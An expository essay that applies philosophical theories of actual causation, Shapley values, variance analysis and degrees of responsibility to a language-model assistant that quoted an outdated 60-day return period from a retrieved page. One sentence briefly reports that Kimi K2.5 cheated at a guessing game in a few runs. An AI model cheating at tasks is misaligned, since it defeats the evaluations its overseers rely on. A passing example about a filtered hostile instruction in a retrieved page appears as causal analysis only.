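The verdict is different if both factors are needed. Suppose the page gives no number and refers only to "our usual return period", and the weights supply the 60. Removing either factor then prevents the answer, so each is a cause by itself. Halpern considers it an advantage of his definition that it distinguishes this case from the redundant one. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther see a tension here, because it is natural to call the pair a cause when both factors are needed, yet Halpern's definition counts the pair as a cause only when either factor would have been enough.

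### Each factor as a cause by itself

An earlier definition, from Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005), gives a different answer because it also lets the investigator set other variables to values they did not have. Suppose the search had missed the old page. The model would then answer 60 only if its weights held the figure. As a safeguard, the definition also requires the answer to stay 60 under this supposition when the weights are as they were, even if other variables return to their actual values. It does, so the weights are a cause by themselves, and by the same reasoning so is the page. In Halpern and Pearl's example, two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest. Either match would have burned the whole forest, and each counts as a cause.

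Investigators already reason this way. Aditya and Gerson found that the country named in their funding email had a clear effect only after they removed other grounds for concern in the original case.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a related test, which counts a condition as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the effect. The retrieved page passes because it forms a sufficient set by itself. Halpern (2008) showed in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that a definition modeled on Wright's test always identifies single factors as causes, never pairs.

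Schaffer argues that each redundant factor is a cause, mainly because each one serves the purposes people expect causes to serve. Someone who knows about only one of the rocks can predict that the window will break, and mentioning that rock is enough to explain the damage. Throwing it harder would have broken the window more violently. A judge would not accept the first vandal's plea of "I didn't do it" just because a second vandal also threw a rock.

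One of Schaffer's examples, taken from the philosopher Louis Loeb, closely resembles the shop's case. A man recalls an acquaintance's name just as a friend whispers it to him. Loeb's intuition is that the man remembers the name, and remembering requires that his earlier knowledge caused his present knowledge. If so, the whisper doesn't stop memory from being a cause, and perhaps a retrieved page doesn't stop the weights from being one. But Loeb thought other cases pointed the other way. When two assassins each fire a fatal shot, he found it unclear that either killed the victim. Schaffer replies that an unclear case can't count against his view.

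Counting only factors that made a difference as causes has an awkward consequence. Andreas and Günther imagine one of the rock throwers in court, where she could truthfully say that the window would have broken anyway. The other thrower could say the same. At the shop, the web team can truthfully say the same about the page and the model's developer about the weights, so by this standard nobody's work caused the wrong answer.

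An incident report should therefore list both factors, whichever definition its writer prefers. The two definitions differ only in what counts as a cause, not in what would happen after any given change. Halpern says he knows no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that it is useful.

### Which alternatives the page could have had

The page and the weights tie only if the old page is compared with no page. If it is compared with a corrected page giving 30 days, and the model follows a page when it has one, the answer changes to 30. On Halpern's 2015 definition, the old page is then a cause by itself. The weights are no longer part of a cause, because changing what they store would not have altered the answer while the old page was in place, and the pair of page and weights is not minimal when the page alone is a cause. On the 2005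 definition, the weights are still a cause.

The removal test therefore shows that two factors were redundant, and the replacement test on the same conversation shows that one page needed correcting.

If we allow every conceivable alternative, though, too many things count as causes. The search may also have fetched a shoe-care guide, and if somebody had added a line to it announcing the new 30-day period, the assistant might have answered correctly. On that reasoning, the guide as it stood was a cause of the error. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to existing definitions in general. Under those definitions, when a robot pushes a block across a table, every object in the room counts as a cause of the block's movement, since any of them could have been in the way.

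The list of causes can be long even in a small case. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, applied Halpern's definition to a card game in which the players took 12 actions in total. Most games had at least 13 actual causes of the result, which is possible because a cause may be a set of actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues also warn that when chance is involved, such verdicts depend partly on how the investigator represents the randomness. The same is true of replays of a sampled answer.

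### Overdetermination and preemption

The example so far doesn't show how the model arrived at 60. Recall from the weights and reading from the page may both have contributed to the choice of that token. This would be overdetermination, in which two factors are both at work and either alone would have produced the output. Or reading the page may have shut off recall, so that the stored figure had no influence. This would be preemption, in which one factor produces the output and prevents a backup from doing so.

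In the standard example of preemption, two children throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle used to be. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw, but nearly everyone says she broke it and Billy didn't.

Halpern represents this by adding the intermediate steps. Let C be 1 if the model copies the figure from the page, and M be 1 if it recalls the figure from its weights. If reading shuts off recall, the equations are:

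- C = R
- M = 1 only if K = 1 and C = 0
- Y = max(C, M)

In the actual conversation, C was 1 and M was 0. An investigator may now freeze M at its actual value of 0 and take the page away. Nothing is copied, recall stays silent, and Y falls to 0, so the page is a cause by itself. Changing K to 0 has no effect whatever is frozen, because the model still copies the figure. The weights' memory of the policy is no part of the cause. (The weights in general are still relevant, since the model needs them to read the page.)

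Freezing solves a problem that Lewis's 1973 theory could not. In that theory, a cause starts a chain of events, none of which would have happened without the one before. The theory works if Suzy's rock knocks Billy's off course, but it fails if Billy's rock arrives too late, because the bottle would have broken even if Suzy's rock had missed. Similarly, in a model, reading might prevent recall from starting, or recall might run but come too late to affect the token.

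The freezing step also has a drawback. Suppose a retrieved page contains a hostile instruction, a filter detects it and adds a warning, and the model answers safely. The answer would also have been safe without the page. But if the investigator freezes the instruction's presence in the input while removing its retrieval, the filter has nothing to detect, no warning appears and the answer is unsafe. Halpern's definition therefore counts the attack as a cause of the safe answer. Andreas and Günther raise this objection with the example of a hiker who ducks under a falling boulder, and argue that the method fails here for the same reason it succeeds with preemption. Elsewhere, they base their own analysis on production, the way one event brings about another, and add only a weak requirement of difference-making.

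Removal tests cannot distinguish overdetermination from preemption. The model answers 60 unless the retrieved page and the figure stored in the weights are both missing. This is true whether reading and recall both run (overdetermination) or either one shuts off the other (preemption). Determining which route was active takes evidence from inside the model.

Putting an invented figure on the page can hint at which source produced the original answer of 60 days. If the page is edited to say 47 days and the assistant answers 47, it followed the page over the weights when the two conflicted. That makes it more plausible that the 60 also came from the page, but doesn't prove it, because the assistant may draw on both sources when they agree.

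Preemption can even give the true source a negative score. Suppose the model relies on a page whenever it has one, but this page's layout is so confusing that the model gets 60 from it in only 85% of runs. From memory, it would have answered 60 in 95% of runs. Removing the page makes 60 more likely, so the page's leave-one-out score is log(0.85/0.95), or about −0.11. Yet in every run that produced 60 with the page present, the figure came from the page. Schaffer describes the same pattern with a weak but determined vandal who breaks a window, even though his throwing first made a break less likely by stopping a stronger, more timid vandal from throwing.

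The way an investigator writes the equations can accidentally decide which factor counts as the cause. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that has two sufficient causes, a match and lightning. Adding a single variable for "match without lightning" makes the lightning a cause by itself and removes the match from the cause. He considers this a feature because the choice of variables reflects what the investigator cares about. But in a dispute between a web team and a model developer, either side could choose variables that favor it. Anyone who writes an equation in which reading the context shuts off recall from the weights should have evidence that the model works that way internally.

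### Scores for what a model already knows

In practice redundancy is rarely perfect. The page might raise the probability of "60" from 0.95 to 0.99, which gives it a leave-one-out score of only about 0.04. It might also change the wording around the number. The philosopher Martin Bunzl argued that real overdetermination never occurs, since each rock affects exactly how the window shatters. Schaffer objects that by this standard a hound baying in the distance helps to cause a murder, because its sound slightly affects how the murder happens. An investigator can avoid the problem by deciding in advance which feature of the answer matters, here the number of days.

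In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (July 2026), Trinh, Zhu and Szyller of Aalto University measured how redundancy affects scores of this kind. They built a benchmark of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six supporting passages. Three passages came from documents they also used to fine-tune the models, so that the weights would hold the same knowledge. The other three came from documents they left out of the fine-tuning. They shuffled the passages and had GPT-4o join them into one readable document, keeping track of where each passage came from.

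The three models tested, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, have public weights. The fine-tuning added knowledge. Without any passages, Llama's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 53.8% to 96.8%.

The study compared four attribution methods. ContextCite and AttriBoT estimate the effect of removing passages. TracLLM repeatedly halves a long context to find the important passages. It scores each one by the effect of removing it and by how much it helps when it is the only context. TokenShapley compares the model's internal states for the answer with those for the context.

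Two of the measures test whether a method has found the passages that the original model needs, before any fine-tuning. The researchers first took the gain in accuracy from having all six passages rather than none. Sufficiency is the share of that gain that the top-ranked passages recover when the model sees only them. Necessity is the share that the model loses when those passages are missing. The third measure, consistency, compares each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning, giving most weight to the top places. It equals 1 if the rankings are identical. For Qwen3 32B, with only the top-ranked passage counted, the results were:

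| Method | Sufficiency | Necessity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The gap between the first two columns reflects redundancy. TracLLM's top passage recovers 86% of the gain by itself, but removing it reduces the gain by only 25%, since the other five passages make up for most of the loss. With TracLLM's top three passages, sufficiency reaches 1.00 but necessity is only 0.44. An investigator can expose this redundancy between passages by removing several at once, but deleting text from the input cannot remove the copy in the weights.

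The figures for Llama call for more caution because, for three of the four methods, every sufficiency and necessity value is a multiple of one eighth. This suggests that the values are based on a small gain or few questions.

Across all three models, consistency ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.3 on this measure, so at the lower end the rankings before and after fine-tuning were little more alike than chance. Some of the change may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the added knowledge, and fine-tuning the same models on unrelated text would show how much. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM fell after fine-tuning, as expected from redundancy, while TokenShapley's hardly changed.

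In the last test, source separation, the researchers converted each method's scores into a label for every passage, either "in the weights" or "only in the context". They assumed that if removing a relevant passage barely mattered, the weights already contained its information. They used only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any passages and the original model got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, and all four methods stayed close to that. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama. For the two 8B models, the researchers also tried every possible cutoff and again found results near chance, so a poorly chosen cutoff doesn't explain the failure.

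### Supporting an answer and making a difference to it

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods give unfaithful scores when the weights already hold what a passage states. They argue that a passage that contributes to an answer still contributes if the weights also hold the fact, so its score should not change. This is true if contributing means supporting the answer. The returns page still states that customers have 60 days, whatever the model has memorized.

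A removal score measures how much the answer depends on the passage. When the model learns the policy, the answer depends less on the page, so the score should fall. In the shop's case, a score near zero correctly shows that deleting the page would have made little or no difference to what the customer heard. The study describes an attribution score as a property of the context and the model together, which gives no reason to expect the same score after the model changes. It also adopts the usual definition of contribution as an effect on the model's output, and distinguishes this from corroboration, where a source supports a statement. Its requirement that scores stay constant fits corroboration better than contribution.

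The separation result has a similar explanation. The fine-tuned model could already answer the questions used for that test without any passages, so all six passages were largely redundant, including the three it had never trained on. An ideal measure of dependence could therefore have given all six low scores. The labels record where each passage came from, not whether the model used its weights or the passage for a particular answer. The result does show that a low score for a relevant passage isn't enough to conclude that the passage was in the training data.

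Support and dependence can come apart in both directions:

| | Removing it changes the answer | Removing it changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| It states the answer | The only source of the 60-day figure | The old page, when the weights also hold 60 |
| It does not state the answer | A prompt line that makes the model prefer older pages | The shoe-care guide |

The researchers are right that confusing a passage's influence on an answer with its support for that answer does harm. In one of their examples, a programming assistant recommends a command that works only in older versions of a software library. The documentation confirms that the command works in those versions, but the model's weights may already contain this information, so the documentation gets a low score. A product that discards low-scoring passages would then throw away the text that a user needs to check the recommendation.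 The researchers see a similar risk in SelfCite, which uses the removal test as a training reward. A sentence that fully supports the answer would earn little reward if the weights already contained the same information.

A product that cites sources should check whether the cited passage states what the answer claims. The outdated returns page would pass that check because it supports the answer of 60 days. The check can't show that the policy has changed, or that the model would have given the customer the same wrong number without the page.

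## Why contributions cannot always be divided into shares

A team that agrees on several causes may still want to know which was the most significant. Ranking them suggests that each cause accounts for a share of the effect and that the shares add up to the whole. Some outputs do divide this way. If one retrieved page supplies the return period and another supplies the shop's address, each page accounts for its part of the answer. The wrong answer about returns is harder to divide, as some hypothetical error rates show.

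Suppose the assistant searches with the customer's own words, so the model version has no influence on which page arrives. The shop counts an answer as wrong if it flatly promises 60 days, but not if it adds that the page looks old and the customer should check. Staff run every combination of page, prompt and version many times and find these error rates:

| | Old version, neutral prompt | New version, neutral prompt | Old version, firm prompt | New version, firm prompt |
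|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current page | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outdated page | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The customer had the outdated page, the new version and the firm prompt, a combination that goes wrong nine times out of ten.

### Removing factors and adding them

Starting from the customer's setup, the shop can undo each change separately, leaving the other two in place. Going back to the old model version lowers the error rate from 0.9 to 0.3, an effect of 0.6. Going back to the neutral prompt also lowers it by 0.6. Restoring the current page lowers it to zero, an effect of 0.9. The three effects add up to 2.1, although the error rate to be explained is only 0.9.

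The shop can also start from the old version, the neutral prompt and the current page, and change one factor at a time. The new version adds nothing, the firm prompt adds nothing, and the outdated page adds 0.2. These effects total 0.2, which leaves most of the errors unexplained.

Both calculations are correct. They disagree because the factors interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of another. With the outdated page, the upgrade raises the error rate by 0.1 under the neutral prompt and by 0.6 under the firm one. With the current page, it has no effect. The shop therefore cannot report a single number as "the effect of the upgrade".

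Some interactions disappear when effects are measured on a different scale. Two changes that don't add up in percentage points may add up in log-odds, the scale that ContextCite uses. The interaction between the version and the prompt remains in log-odds. If their effects added up on that scale, together they would produce an error rate of about 0.42 with the outdated page, less than half the actual rate.

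The 0.9 can be broken down further by subtracting from each combination what its smaller parts already explain:

| What has to be present | Error rate it adds |
|---|---|
| The outdated page | 0.2 |
| The outdated page and the new version | 0.1 |
| The outdated page and the firm prompt | 0.1 |
| All three | 0.5 |

The 0.5, which is more than half of the error rate, arises only when all three factors are present. Removing any one factor eliminates it, so the removal effects count it three times. They also count each 0.1 twice, which brings their sum to 2.1. The effects of adding each factor alone to the original setup count only the 0.2.

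### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) describes a player's Shapley value as the amount that the player adds on joining the team, averaged over all the orders in which the team could form. The shop's three changes can happen in six orders:

| Order of the changes | Added by the version | Added by the prompt | Added by the page |
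|---|---|---|---|
| Version, prompt, page | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt, version, page | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Version, page, prompt | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Prompt, page, version | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Page, version, prompt | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Page, prompt, version | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Average (total divided by 6) | 0.217 | 0.217 | 0.467 |

The averages add up to 0.9, apart from rounding. The shop could report that the page was 52% responsible and that the version and the prompt were each 24% responsible.

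The averaging gives the same result as splitting each joint piece equally among the factors it depends on. The page gets its own 0.2, half of each 0.1, and a third of the 0.5, for a total of 0.467. Nothing in the error rates makes an equal split the correct one, even if it sounds fair.

The Shapley value also gives every order the same weight, including orders that never happened. Suppose the page went out of date first, then somebody wrote the firm prompt, and the upgrade came last. In that order the page adds 0.2, the prompt 0.1 and the upgrade 0.6, so the upgrade is the largest contributor. *Asymmetric Shapley values* proposes using causal knowledge to give some orders more weight than others. However, the upgrade gets 0.6 mainly because it came last, and whichever change comes last is credited with all the joint effects it is part of.

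The shares also depend on how the investigator groups the factors. If one supplier provides both the model and the prompt, the shop might treat them as a single factor, which leaves two possible orders. The page then gets the average of 0.9 and 0.2, or 0.55, and its share rises from 52% to 61% even though the assistant's behavior hasn't changed.

### Bricks and mortar

The biologist Richard Lewontin argued that when causes interact to produce a single event, it is conceptually impossible to assign each one a quantity of the result. He was writing about genes and environment, in a 1974 paper reprinted as *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006). If two men build a wall by laying bricks side by side, their contributions can be measured by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume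 of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin thought it just as absurd to say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes.

The philosopher Elliott Sober compared this problem with one in physics in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988). When gravity and an electrical force both act on a particle, a physicist can calculate the acceleration each would produce alone, and the two add up to the actual acceleration. Nobody can separate the contributions of genes and environment to a plant this way, because genes without an environment produce no plant.

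The shop can't divide the 0.5 between the new version and the firm prompt, just as one can't divide the wall between the person who mixed the mortar and the person who laid the bricks. If the rate with both changes had been 0.4 instead of 0.9, each change would have added 0.1 regardless of the other, and the shop could have compared their contributions the way one compares two bricklayers by counting the bricks each laid.

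Lewontin's argument does not cast doubt on the eight error rates or the differences between them. A shop deciding which repair to make first can still use the removal effects. Each one measures how far a single repair would lower the error rate by itself, so the effects don't need to add up to any particular total.

### What the axioms establish

Defenders of Shapley values reply that the equal split isn't arbitrary, because no other method satisfies four reasonable conditions, or axioms. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists them:

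- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total effect.
- Missingness: a factor that adds nothing to any combination gets a share of zero.
- Symmetry: two factors that add the same amount to every combination get equal shares.
- Linearity: if one quantity is the sum of two others, a factor's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) quotes a strong claim that Strumbelj and Kononenko made in 2010, that these conditions together ensure that the scores reflect any effect an input might have on the output. The conditions are useful for dividing a bill. If the web team, the prompt's author and the model's developer have to split the cost of honoring the 60-day promise, they may well accept all four conditions as fair, and those conditions then determine what each one pays.

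The shares may not measure causation. Efficiency requires them to add up to the whole effect, which assumes what Lewontin denies. *Feature Importance* (2023), a critique of Shapley values in statistics, objects that importance need not be additive when factors interact. It also asks, "What does a Shapley value of 7.2 mean?" The same question applies to the shop's 0.217, because no change to the version, the prompt or the page, alone or together, would alter the error rate by that amount. The uniqueness proof shows which shares meet the four conditions, but it gives no reason to want shares that meet them.

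Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that Shapley-value methods have mathematical problems, and that fixing these problems adds complications, such as a need for causal reasoning. The shares depend heavily on the numbers that go into the calculation, which in many versions measure how well a factor predicts the outcome. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that under one common version, a factor gets a share of zero only if it is independent of the outcome and of every other factor. If the search retrieved the old page more often in the evening, the time of day could be assigned a share of the blame for the wrong answers.

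*Practical do-Shapley Explanations* deals with this by computing the values from interventions. The shop's calculation does the same, since its staff set the page, the prompt and the version. The error rates are therefore causal facts, but the rule for dividing them still comes from the axioms.

Even shares computed from interventions can assign responsibility to a factor that played no part. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else without checking. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values, tends to divide the responsibility about equally between her gender and her credit, although the bank never looked at her credit. Urbaniak and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's reliance on correlation.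 But each factor still gets exactly half if the calculation uses interventions and compares Alice with a man who has good credit, because either her gender or her bad credit would be enough for rejection. The calculation uses only the bank's decision for each kind of applicant, which doesn't show whether the bank checked Alice's credit.

This is preemption, and their remedy resembles Halpern's. They hold some intermediate steps at their actual values, then measure whether changing a factor would change the outcome and whether the outcome would persist with the factor unchanged. Halpern's definition needs only one suitable set of steps to hold fixed, but they average over many sets to get a graded score. This score correctly ranks Alice's gender above her credit. The analyst chooses how much each set counts, so the exact score is still partly a matter of convention. The method also needs a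 causal model of the steps, which the operator of a language model rarely has.

### Shares of variance

Lewontin thought that scientists could not say how much of a plant's height came from its genes, so they had instead asked how much of the variation in height across many plants was associated with differences in their genes. The standard technique, analysis of variance, expresses each plant's deviation from the average as the sum of a genetic effect, an environmental effect, an interaction between the two and a remainder.

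Such a share describes a population of conversations, so it can change with the mix of conversations while the causes of the customer's wrong answer stay the same. Suppose that every conversation at the shop retrieves the outdated page, half run on the new version, and half of those on each version have the firm prompt. The variance of the error rate across these conversations is 0.077. The version accounts for 40% of it, the prompt for another 40%, and their interaction for 20%. If nine in ten conversations ran on the new version instead, the version's share would fall to 12% and the prompt's would rise to 82%. If all of them did, the version's share would be zero.

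A small share can therefore mean that a factor has little effect or that it hardly varied, and analysis of variance can't distinguish the two. Lewontin was arguing against the belief that a highly heritable trait must be hard to change. Even if all the variation in a trait is associated with genetic differences, a simple change in the environment could alter the trait completely.

Lewontin showed that variation can increase when a factor stops varying, so a factor's share also cannot be read as the amount of variation that would then disappear. If the shop goes from running half its conversations on the new version to running all of them on it, the variance rises from 0.077 to 0.09, because the prompt has a larger effect under the new version.

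The philosopher Robert Northcott writes in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) that most people accept there is no basis for crediting genes over environment in a single case. He argues that analysis of variance is a poor measure of causal strength even for populations.

Lewontin wanted scientists to study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The shop's eight error rates form such a table. Lewontin noted that nobody can produce one for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same genotype in a variety of environments. A software team can run the same weights with any system prompt and any retrieved page, so it has much less reason to settle for shares of variance.

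### Variance in the output of language models

Researchers have nevertheless begun to split the variance in model outputs. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, gave 12 models 10 versions of a prompt asking for uses for a plastic bottle, and collected 100 answers for each pairing. One version stated the task plainly. Five used a strategy, such as giving an example or telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. The other four made minor changes, such as adding typing errors. Software rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5 and counted them. The variance divided as follows, with the interaction for the number of ideas calculated as what the other figures leave over:

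| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Repeated runs | 10.56% | 33.70% |

The prompt accounts for 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas, and both figures depend on which prompts were tested. As Haase and colleagues acknowledge, none of the ten prompts asked for more or fewer ideas. An instruction to list exactly five would probably have had a large effect on the number. Prompts with only minor changes scored about the same as the plain prompt, so a study that used only those would probably have found that prompts hardly matter for originality.

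How much the model mattered also depended on the prompt. The variance between models in originality was 0.037 under the plain prompt and three times as much, 0.112, under the "most creative person" prompt. Grok 4.1 ranked first under that prompt but as low as eleventh under others, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second under every prompt.

Haase and colleagues point out that the 41% for "model" also covers the provider's default settings, the serving infrastructure and any system prompt the provider adds, so it is not a share for the weights either. The figure for repeated runs may include the effects of server load and unannounced updates as well as random sampling. That figure is between 11% and 34%, which is probably their most useful finding for an investigator and is another reason to run each version many times.

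Other studies separate the factors differently. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits benchmark scores into the difficulty of the question, the wording of the prompt and run-to-run chance. Its main analysis combines the last two, so it presents the prompt's share as an upper bound. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the model as fixed, so the model's own contribution drops out of the sum and only its interactions with questions and prompts remain. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, adds a term for changes in a model over time, which can look like random noise to anyone who collects all their data at once.

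*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports separate spreads instead of dividing a total. It measures how much a model's answers vary over 10 random seeds with one wording, how much they vary over 30 wordings with random sampling turned off, and how far apart the models' average answers are. This format seems less misleading when the parts may interact, though each spread still depends on the settings the researchers held fixed. None of these studies' breakdowns includes a term for retrieved documents, so they can't be used to compare the effects of the weights and the prompt with the effect of the retrieved context.

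### Degrees of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) grades causes without dividing the effect among them. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other factors that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. A factor that isn't a cause has a degree of zero. The paper uses the more permissive of the two definitions of cause from Halpern's work, under which each of two redundant factors is a cause by itself.

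When the weights and the outdated page both hold the 60-day figure, the answer depends on the page only after somebody changes the weights, so k is 1 and the page's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The weights also have a degree of 1/2. When the answer needs both, it already depends on each, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1, for a total of 2. Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election with 11 voters. In a 6–5 result, each vote for the winner has a degree of 1. In an 11–0 result, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each vote has a degree of 1/6.

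The figure helps engineers plan repairs, since k + 1 is the number of changes in the smallest repair that involves the factor. They can also read a low degree as a sign of fault tolerance, because no single component is critical.

It is a poor measure of size, however, and Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They describe a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. Intuitively the first person is more responsible, but the formula treats them alike. (The paper gives both a degree of 1/2, although by its definition each should get 1, since the porch would have held without either load.)

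The degree also depends on how the investigator counts factors. If the election model treats ten of the voters as a single variable, the remaining voter's degree in the 11–0 result rises from 1/6 to 1/2. In the shop example, suppose the search retrieves two copies of the old page and the weights also hold the figure. Each copy has a degree of 1/3 if the investigator counts them separately, but the two together have a degree of 1/2 if they are counted as one factor, "the retrieved context".

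This creates a bad incentive, because a web team could lower each page's degree of responsibility by leaving more outdated copies online. Triantafyllou and colleagues designed methods for cases where the factors are the actions of several agents. Under these methods, an agent can't reduce its own responsibility by increasing the number of its actions that would have to change. In their card-game experiments, they also corrected two flaws they had identified in existing definitions of a cause. The largest total change in the players' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method of attribution.

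When chance or ignorance makes the degree of responsibility uncertain, Chockler and Halpern use its expected value, which they call the degree of blame. In one of their examples, a farmer's insecticide raises his neighbor's risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If the neighbor catches a cold, the chance that he would not have caught it without the spraying is one in three, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3.

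The shop can reason in the same way, as long as the new version and the firm prompt never prevent an error that would otherwise have happened. Out of every 90 wrong answers in the customer's setup, 60 would not have occurred with the old version, so the chance that the upgrade made the difference is two in three. The chance for the prompt is also two in three, and the page certainly made the difference. These probabilities can add up to more than 2 because several factors can make the difference to the same answer.

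Courts sometimes refuse to divide responsibility even when a formula is available. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, which suggests each should pay $50. But Chockler and Halpern note that under joint and several liability, a standard doctrine in American law, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money.

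## The factor that actually varied

When every conversation at the shop runs on the new model version, the version accounts for none of the variance in wrong answers, however strongly it affects them. Lewontin took this as a warning against reading shares of variance as measures of causal power. The philosopher C. Kenneth Waters treats it as a guide to which factor to call a cause. His *Causes that Make a Difference* (2007) takes up Mill's puzzle of what could justify calling some factors causes and others background, apart from people's interests or biases. His answer is that only some of the causally relevant factors actually differed among the cases at hand.

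One of Waters's examples, which *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?* (Northcott 2009) also discusses, comes from experiments on eye color in fruit flies. Many things inside a fly affect its eye color, including proteins needed to produce it. But only one gene differed among the flies in the experiment, and its differences explained all the differences in color. Waters calls that gene the actual difference-maker. A necessary protein is only a potential difference-maker, because removing it would change a fly's eyes but none of these flies lacked it.

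### Waters's conditions

Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, reproduces the full definition. A factor X is an actual difference-maker for an outcome Y in a population p if it meets four conditions:

1. X causes Y, in Woodward's sense that some intervention on X would change Y.
2. Y actually differs among the members of p.
3. X's effect on Y holds for at least some of the values that other factors actually have in p.
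4. The actual variation in X accounts for at least part of the actual variation in Y.

The test for the fourth condition is what *Explaining Individual Differences* (Ward, 2023) calls a swapping intervention. It gives one member of the population the value of X that another member really had, to see whether Y changes. Replacing a model's weights with random numbers would change every answer, but it isn't a swap, because no customer ever talked to a model with random weights.

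To be *the* actual difference-maker, X must meet stricter versions of the last two conditions. Its effect must hold across all the variation in other factors within p, and X must fully account for the differences in Y. This means that members with the same X have the same Y, that giving everyone one member's value of X would make Y the same for all, and that no swap of any other factor would change Y. The shop's firm prompt fails the strict version if some conversations retrieve the outdated page and others the current one, because the prompt causes no errors when the page is correct. It can still be one of several actual difference-makers.

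### Three populations

A population is any set of cases being compared. One natural choice is everyone who used a particular model version last week, across all the businesses that have built on it. These users all had the same weights, so swapping one user's weights for another's would change nothing, and the weights can't explain differences in their outputs. System prompts, retrieved documents, users' messages and random draws all differed, so any of them might. If the population is only one shop's customers, the system prompt is usually ruled out too, because they all get the same one. The weights did vary if the provider updated the model midweek without announcing it, so it is worth checking that there was only one version.

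An engineer can also save a set of inputs, including the documents, and run each one many times on the old and new versions. If the sampling settings and serving software are the same, any difference in an input's error rate beyond what chance would produce has to come from the weights, which are then the actual difference-maker for that rate. At the shop, the weights account for the jump in errors with the outdated page and the firm prompt. With the current page, neither version makes errors, so there is no difference to explain, the second condition fails, and there is no actual difference-maker.

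Suppose instead that the shop reruns the customer's exact input 100 times on the new version and gets 90 wrong answers and 10 right ones. The weights, the prompt and the page are the same every time, and only the sampling noise differs. Giving every run the same noise would make all 100 answers agree, and no other factor has a second value to swap in, so sampling passes even the strict test. Comparing the reruns with each other explains only why some came out wrong and others right, while the shared setup explains why the error rate is 90%.

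The same reasoning applies to the few runs in which Kimi K2.5 cheated at the guessing game. Those runs differed from its other runs only by chance. To find out why an earlier model cheated far more often, the researchers would need to compare runs from both models.

### What people call a cause

People draw much the same line without any theory. Cheng and Novick (1991), in *Causes versus enabling conditions*, proposed that a causal question brings to mind a particular set of cases, which they call the focal set. People then compare how often the effect occurs with and without each factor:

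ΔP = P(effect when the factor is present) − P(effect when the factor is absent)

A plausible factor with a noticeable ΔP counts as a cause. If a factor is present in every case, people can't calculate its ΔP, because they have no cases without it to compare. They then treat the factor as an enabling condition if it makes a difference in some other set of cases they know about, and as irrelevant if it doesn't.

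In one of their experiments, 78 students read two stories about plants. A farmer's corn ripened in some of his fields but not in others, and the fields had the same sunlight and water but different soil. Dandelions grew in some parts of a family's yard but not in others, and there the soil and water were the same but the sunlight differed. All the students knew that plants need nutrients, sunlight and water. Among those who understood the questions as intended, these proportions called each factor a cause:

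| | Corn (only the soil differed) | Dandelions (only the sunlight differed) |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrients in the soil | 90% | 7% |
| Sunlight | 12% | 93% |

Water did not vary in either story, and 84% called it a mere condition. The pattern was the same whether four of the five fields had rich soil or only one did. This is evidence against the idea that people simply pick the rarest factor, although other experiments find that people blame unusual factors more.

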